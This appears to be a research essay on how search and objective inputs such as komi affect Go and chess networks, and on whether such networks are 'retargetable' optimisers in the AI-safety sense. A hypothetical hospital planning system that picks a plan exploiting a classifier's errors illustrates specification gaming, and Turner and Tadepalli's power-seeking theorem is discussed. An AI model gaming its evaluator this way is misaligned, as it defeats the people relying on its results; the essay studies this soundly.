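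On 50x50 Go boards, more search widened the gap between two networks. Friday9i matched the March 2025 version of the large-board specialist against the September 2024 version. The newer one led by about 350 Elo at 10 visits per move and about 900 at 100 visits, where it won 398 games and lost 2. With so few losses, the lead at 100 visits could be anywhere from about 700 to 1,300 Elo, but even 700 is double the lead at 10 visits.

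*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that, in ordinary Go, KataGo networks keep their relative strengths across different amounts of search, and all of them gain a lot from it. The latest network at the time, without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against an older network with 1,600 visits, which puts it about 820 Elo behind.

The 50x50 result shows that search magnified a difference between networks, not that it can make up for a weak one. A program with 10 visits mostly plays the moves its policy suggests, but with 100 the value output has more influence, and the newer network's values may have been much better. The match measures only the difference between the two networks, so the older one might have gained a little from the extra visits, gained nothing or even played worse. Playing the older network against itself, with 100 visits on one side and 10 on the other,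 would settle this.

The visit counts are also tiny for such a board. White has 2,500 possible replies to Black's first move, so 100 visits leave almost all of them unexamined.

### KataGo against an exact solver

The effect of search is easier to see when the right answer is known. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses 22 Go endgame problems from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. White can win each problem by half a point with perfect play. An exact solver can find the winning moves because the board divides into separate areas that it can analyse one at a time. The paper also uses modified versions with clearer borders between the areas, positions from perfect games starting from nine of the modified problems, and smaller problems made from parts of problem C.11.

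The table shows how often a weak KataGo network with 6 blocks and a strong one with 18 each chose a correct move, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
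| Parts of C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A small search helped in every case. On the hard problems, it let the strong network solve about three more positions out of 22, and the weak network one more. The last two sets are easier because many positions have several winning moves and fewer points still undecided.

Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily on three of the four sets but solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems, roughly what the strong network achieved with no search. The strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. The hard sets have so few problems that one extra mistake lowers the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the fall may be partly noise.

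The individual cases are more convincing. In the modified version of C.11, the strong network chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one after a longer search. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high win rates throughout, so the search had little basis for choosing between them. In problem C.3, the network never found the only winning move. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a losing move that had started with a low policy probability.

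One possible reason that more search makes a choice worse is that it examines more unfinished positions, and so has more chances to find one that the network overrates. The formula favours high values, so the search then visits that position more. The problems are also hard to search because moves in separate areas can be played in many orders, about 137 billion if six areas each have a sequence of three moves. Many of these orders lead to the same position, but a tree search still has to consider moves from all the areas together, while the solver treats each area separately.

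Something similar happens in chess. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared Leela Chess Zero with tables of perfect endgame play. According to Husna and Müller's summary, deeper search was very effective overall, but in some cases a small search switched from the network's correct move to a wrong one.

The Go problems show that a strong network with a long search can still miss a win when the network's values are wrong. Such mistakes were fairly rare, since with 500 visits per move the strong network kept the win in 90.8% of its games against the solver from the perfect-game positions. KataGo was playing under familiar rules in the Go problems, so they don't measure the effect of an unfamiliar setting.

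### A million simulations, or new training

Zahavy and colleagues compared search with retraining, using chess positions that people had collected or composed to fool engines. One set consists of long tactical puzzles. The other, the Penrose set, includes fortresses, where the weaker side can hold a draw indefinitely. They gave AlphaZero a million simulations per position, then gave the same number to a version that had started some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions.

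| Training | Tactical puzzles solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Also from the puzzle positions | 76.5% | 96.2% |

The retrained version had been trained on the test positions, so its scores partly reflect familiarity. But in a separate test, it also solved 88% of the Penrose positions that the researchers had held back from training. Both versions used the same rules and amount of search, so the difference came from training. These networks were weaker than the full AlphaZero, and the puzzles are much harder for engines than typical unfamiliar positions, so the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere.

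Search corrected the network in one fortress. The ordinary network expected White to win, but after the search its estimate was close to a draw, which is correct. In a second position, where White can draw with the right king moves, the network predicted a White win and the search predicted a White loss. Search gets little information in a fortress because the game may end only when 50 moves without progress make it a draw, so the true result can be a hundred half-moves away.

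### How near does the end have to be?

On a very small board, a program can search until it has a proof. *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents the first solution of the empty 5x5 Go board under positional superko, and its program also solves 8x8 Hex. Estimates of who is winning guide the search, but a wrong estimate only slows it down, because the final result is based on finished games. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) also describes work that uses neural networks to help solve 7x7 openings in a form of kill-all Go. A network outside its range could still be useful there, as long as it suggests good moves early enough.

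A full game of chess or 19x19 Go is far too long to search to the end, so search should help most when a player can force checkmate, a decisive capture or the end of the game within a few moves, even if the network has never seen the setting. This is probably one reason why shuffling the back rank hardly weakened Stockfish. A short search could also help in principle against the passing attack on KataGo, because the attacker's reply ends the game and the program then counts the score.

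For most of a game on a large board, search cannot reach the end. On a 30x30 board, checking every move and every reply means examining about 810,000 positions, and the game may last hundreds more moves. Search can still settle local fights, but it relies on the network to estimate whether a large group will live and who is ahead. If those estimates are wrong in the same way throughout the tree, more visits mostly repeat the error.

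A direct test would measure how many more visits an ordinary KataGo network needs to match the specialist's strength. Friday9i has posted some games on a 33x33 board with a tenfold difference in visits and a five-stone handicap, both apparently in the ordinary network's favour, but without an overall score.

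## Does an objective input make a network retargetable?

A komi input lets a user specify a new goal, but the network may not play well for it. Some AI safety researchers treat the ability to pursue a substituted goal competently as a sign of real optimisation, because a machine that only repeats fixed habits would go on as before. This is harder to test than it sounds because researchers apply the word "retargetable" to different things.

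### What has to be retargetable?

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. Such a system is retargetable if a microscopic change can make it optimise for a different target. A robot that carries a vase to a certain place is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers makes it carry the vase elsewhere. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley isn't retargetable, but Flint still counts it as a weak optimising system, so he doesn't require optimisers to be retargetable.

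A complete Go program seems to meet Flint's condition at ordinary komi values. The opponent's moves disturb its progress, and changing the komi, a single number, changes which final boards it aims for. Flint considers the whole system, so either the network or the search can be the part that adjusts to the new komi.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes setting a network's goal from the inside, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process within the network, along with an internal concept of whatever people want the system to pursue. Researchers would find both and make that concept the search's target, without relying on training to instil the right goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, and he says either assumption could fail.

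*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines retargetability mathematically for a decision procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a list of rewards, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the parameter turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B.

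In their Pac-Man example, A is death by a ghost, and B contains two outcomes, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and an outcome in B is best in the other four. The theorem generalises this count. If B contains more outcomes that could be best than A does, most parameter settings lead to B.

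The definition does not require competence. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random qualifies, because it favours survival under every setting, so no setting needs rearranging. A procedure that always eats the cherry qualifies for the same reason, even though it can't be directed to any other outcome. The definition suits a theorem about which outcomes are common, but it can't be used to test whether KataGo follows its komi input.

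Turner and Tadepalli also treat retargetability as a property of the training process rather than of the policy it produces. The difference matters in Hex. Soemers and colleagues' method could train a network for either the usual or the reversed goal, but the network trained on the usual goal lost every game played with the reversed one.

### Do the heuristics survive a new goal?

A system's general search may work badly after somebody changes its goal. In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that an efficient system might consider only ten plans, so most of its skill would lie in generating those ten. A new goal could require a different way of generating plans.

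Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve any goal, but its evaluation of positions and its endgame tables are for winning at chess. They would be no use if the goal were to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. (A player starts with eight pawns and can't gain more, so this particular goal takes no skill. Keeping as many pawns as possible until the end would be a better example.)

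AlphaZero-style programs have the same problem if a developer changes only the scoring rule in the search.

Wentworth replies that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance helps find a route between any two points. His argument fits komi quite well, since knowing which groups will live is useful whether White receives 5 points or 50. It fits less well when a new rule turns a good result into a bad one.

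Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that training would produce a "goal slot" separate from the machinery for achieving goals. They argue that full separation is inefficient because the system has to keep knowledge that is irrelevant to its present goal. This argument is strong for Leela Zero, since being able to play at komi 30 did not help it in training. It is weaker for KataGo, whose training rewarded using the komi input, though mostly for values near 7.

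They add that an explicit internal goal may be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans, it may pick one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. The outcome depends on the stated goal, the plans the model proposes and the classifier's errors in rating them. A Go program similarly combines proposals from its policy with evaluations from its value output.

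*Searching for Search* (2022) argues that researchers don't yet know what "search" means in general or which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn. A behavioural test is useful here because researchers can run it without first settling those questions.

### Measuring the loss

The test compares the result a network achieves when its input says g with the best result anyone could achieve for g. Results at different goals need a common scale. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, use one on which optimal behaviour scores 1 and random behaviour scores 0. Applied to a game network, the score is

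S(g) = (network's result − random result) / (best result − random result),

with all three results judged by g. The loss is 1 − S(g).

Suppose Black has two options near the end of a Go game. The safe one leaves Black five points ahead on the board. The gamble has a 30% chance of leaving Black 15 points ahead and otherwise leaves Black five points behind. A network that learned to play at komi 3.5 and ignores any other komi value in its input always chooses the safe option.

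| Komi | Safe option wins | Gamble wins | Random choice wins | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 30% | 65% | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0% | 30% | 15% | −1 |
| 20.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

At komi 3.5 the network gets a perfect score without using its objective input. The test needs a control in which the same network is scored on the new goal while its objective input still shows the old one. If the result is the same, the input contributed nothing. In most positions, many komi changes would give the same result, because the same move is best before and after the change.

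The network scores worse than random at komi 9.5 because it is good at achieving a different goal. The score in the last row is undefined because no choice can win, which is another reason to test extreme komi values only from positions that those values make fair.

Nobody knows the best possible result in a full game of Go, so the loss has to be measured against a specialist network instead, as a gap in Elo. You could plot this gap against komi, with one curve for when the komi input matches the game's actual komi and another for when the input is fixed at 7. The network is retargetable by its input at the komi values where the gap is small with matching input and clearly larger with fixed input. No published test of KataGo has produced these two curves.

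### Three explanations for a network that passes

If a network has a small loss throughout its training range, and the control shows that changing the input matters, there are at least three possible explanations.

The first is that the network contains a general procedure that takes the goal as an input. In the example, it might predict the possible final leads for each option and then count how many exceed the komi. Only the last step uses komi, so the network could choose correctly at a komi it was never trained on.

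The second is that the network has learned a smooth family of separate responses. Suppose it trained only at komi 3.5, where the safe option is right, and 12.5, where the gamble is right. The correct choice changes at komi 5, but the network's choice might change at 8. It would then play safe at 6.5 and be sure to lose. Closely spaced training values would make such errors small. Beyond 12.5, training doesn't determine what the network does.

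The third explanation is that the search around the network does the retargeting. Even if the network hardly responds to komi, the program can play both options out and count the points under the new rule. This works when the end of the game is near.

| Setting | General procedure | Family of responses | Surrounding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komi between trained values | Small loss | Small loss if the trained values are close together | Small loss near the end of the game, larger before |
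| Extreme komi | Small loss until numbers inside the network leave their workable range | Loss grows outside the training range | Loss depends on the moves left, with no sudden change at the edge of training |
| New combination of familiar settings | Small loss if the procedure treats the settings separately | Small loss only if similar combinations occurred | Same as for komi |
| Rule that the input can't express | Network plays for the old goal | Network plays for the old goal | Correct near the end if the program applies the rule |

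Testing a network at intermediate komi is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has learned a general procedure or a family of responses. Even if Leela Zero, which was trained on only two komi values, played reasonably at fractional komi, that would fit both explanations. Testing it on rules that the input can't express, such as Black's goal in Horde, doesn't separate them either, because the network would lack the information it needs in both cases.

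Turning off the search is the simplest way to test the third explanation. If the network's first choice no longer changes correctly with komi, the search was producing the correct changes. If it still does, the network can follow the input on its own, although search may make it stronger.

Extreme komi values distinguish the first two explanations better, as long as the program doesn't cap komi and the value isn't large enough to disrupt the network's calculation.

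Finished positions offer a cleaner version of this test. Black wins by half a point with a board lead of 7 at komi 6.5 or a lead of 61 at komi 60.5, and raising the komi by one point turns either win into a loss. A network that compares the lead with the komi should switch its prediction from win to loss as sharply at a lead of 61 as at 7, even without search. If the switch at 61 is gradual or comes ten points too late, the network probably learned how to respond to the komi values in its training games without learning the general comparison.

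Researchers could also look inside the network for a quantity that matches Black's lead before komi and stays the same when the komi input changes. If changing this quantity by ten points had the same effect on the estimated winner as changing komi by ten, that would be good evidence for the first explanation. The experiment would also be close to what Wentworth proposes for a larger system.

KataGo's documented behaviour is not yet enough to decide between them. Its predicted lead followed the komi closely in hakuseki's four-stone test, but similar games probably occurred in training. In the kill-all network, a komi of 20 is only a label for a different game. A komi input is therefore weak evidence for a general procedure.

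### Why a larger board is a different test

A larger board doesn't change the goal, so it tests general competence. When KataGo passes too early on a 45x45 board, it may be mispredicting which player owns which points, and that error would make it play worse whatever the goal.

A network can also adapt to a new board size without being able to adapt to a new komi, or the reverse. Leela Zero has no ordinary komi input, yet its converted networks played well on 13x13. KataGo might follow an unusual komi perfectly on 19x19 and still play very badly on 45x45.

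Board size is still useful as a control. Unusual komi needs unusual starting positions to be fair, and the network may play those badly whatever komi it is given as input. If KataGo fell 200 Elo behind a specialist at komi 60, some or all of that gap could come from the extra stones on the board. The known gap of about 200 Elo at 25x25, where the goal is unchanged, shows that unfamiliar positions alone can produce a gap that large.

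### What happens with goals left out of training?

Schaul and colleagues tested new goals directly, in small grid mazes where they could calculate the right answer. An ordinary value function estimates how good a state s is for one goal. Their universal value function approximator, V(s, g), estimates how good s is for any goal g, which is usually a place to reach.

One part of the network turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get its estimate. To train it, Schaul and colleagues put the correct values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found short lists that reproduced the table, then trained the two parts of the network to produce those lists.

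They left out three kinds of information:

| Left out of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Individual pairs of state and goal | Behaviour got worse gradually as they removed more pairs |
| A random half of all goals in a one-room, 7x7 maze | Useful behaviour on the other half |
| Every goal in one room of a four-room maze | The network could reach goals in that room |

The first case resembles combining a komi and a board size that were each familiar but never occurred together. The second resembles using a komi between trained values. The random half covered all parts of the maze, so every missing goal had similar ones nearby. Either a general procedure or a family of responses could therefore succeed.

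The third case is the most relevant to extreme komi because a whole region of goals was missing from training. Schaul and colleagues explain that the network can transfer what it has learned to a new region if goals and states share the same features and if training included states from that region. Here, training included states in the fourth room, which helped the network handle goals there.

Komi has a similar connection to the board, since a 60-point lead and a komi of 60 are in the same units. A network that represents both in the same way could use what it has learned about large leads to handle a large komi. KataGo has to compute the lead from the stones but receives komi as a separate number with its own weights, so its input format doesn't ensure that it represents them the same way.

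Schaul and colleagues also found that quite short lists were enough for optimal behaviour, though longer lists kept improving the accuracy of the value estimates. So a network may choose good moves for a new goal while its value estimates for that goal are still poor. A test of Go networks should record both the quality of the moves and the accuracy of the estimates.

These experiments are an easy case because the mazes are tiny, the training used correct values, and every goal was to reach some place. None of the three tests covered avoiding a place after training only on reaching places, which would be closer to reversing the goal of Hex. The experiments do show that a network can act on new goals without search, because it only has to compare estimated values.

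Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, attribute this kind of generalisation to the network's ability to interpolate between task descriptions. They distinguish it from generalisation that uses the dynamics shared by tasks in the same environment. An agent can learn what its actions lead to and then apply a new goal to those predictions.

Komi allows both, since changing it doesn't alter the effect of any move. Predicting final leads and comparing them with the komi relies on those effects staying the same. But, as with CGI's list of win rates, the predictions come from play that aimed to win at another komi, so they may be inaccurate even though the comparison is exact.

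### Asking for more than the data contains

Another family of systems takes the desired result as input. Decision Transformer (2021) learns from recorded behaviour to predict the next action, given the total reward still to come. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high reward.

This request differs from a change of komi. Suppose such a network learned from many games containing the choice in the example above, with the final lead as the reward. If the user asks for a lead of 15, the network should gamble, because only gambles ever led to 15. It would have followed its input correctly, but the average lead would be 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 5 = 1 point, compared with five points from the safe option.

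Training does not determine how the network responds to a request for a lead of 40, because that request is beyond anything in the data. A lead of 40 may also be impossible from that position, so a shortfall is evidence about the network only if a better player could have met the request. Applying the loss test also requires deciding whether the goal is to hit the requested number or to get the highest average.

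### Weak play or the wrong goal?

Someone who believes a network contains a goal-directed procedure can object that failure far from training shows only limited skill, since people who play Go badly are still trying to win. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that humans are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, despite being fully general.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a case where lack of skill limits retargeting. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early learning algorithm DQN can't train a policy that leaves the first room. No reward for items in other rooms can redirect it there, because it never finds them. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable for this reason. If so, a retargeting test always measures competence as well.

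The objection is sound, but it could be used to excuse any failure of any system unless the claim comes with a range of goals. Any system passes if the range contains only the goal it already has, but no system can pass for every possible goal. Flint likewise notes that even a very robust optimising system stops reaching its target if pushed far enough. A testable claim would be that a network is retargetable over komi from 0 to 30 on 19x19, with a loss of at most 50 Elo. The range has to be fixed in advance, since otherwise one could shrink it after each failure.

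The loss test can also help distinguish weak play from play for the wrong goal. The Hex network's 0% win rate against a specialist doesn't distinguish them, because a random player would probably have lost every game too. Matches against a random player would be more informative. A network whose play became effectively random under the reversed goal should win about half of them, while one that still played to connect should lose nearly all.

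This difference matters for Wentworth's proposal because more skill should help a redirected system that is only weak at its new goal, but could make the result worse if the system is still pursuing the old one.
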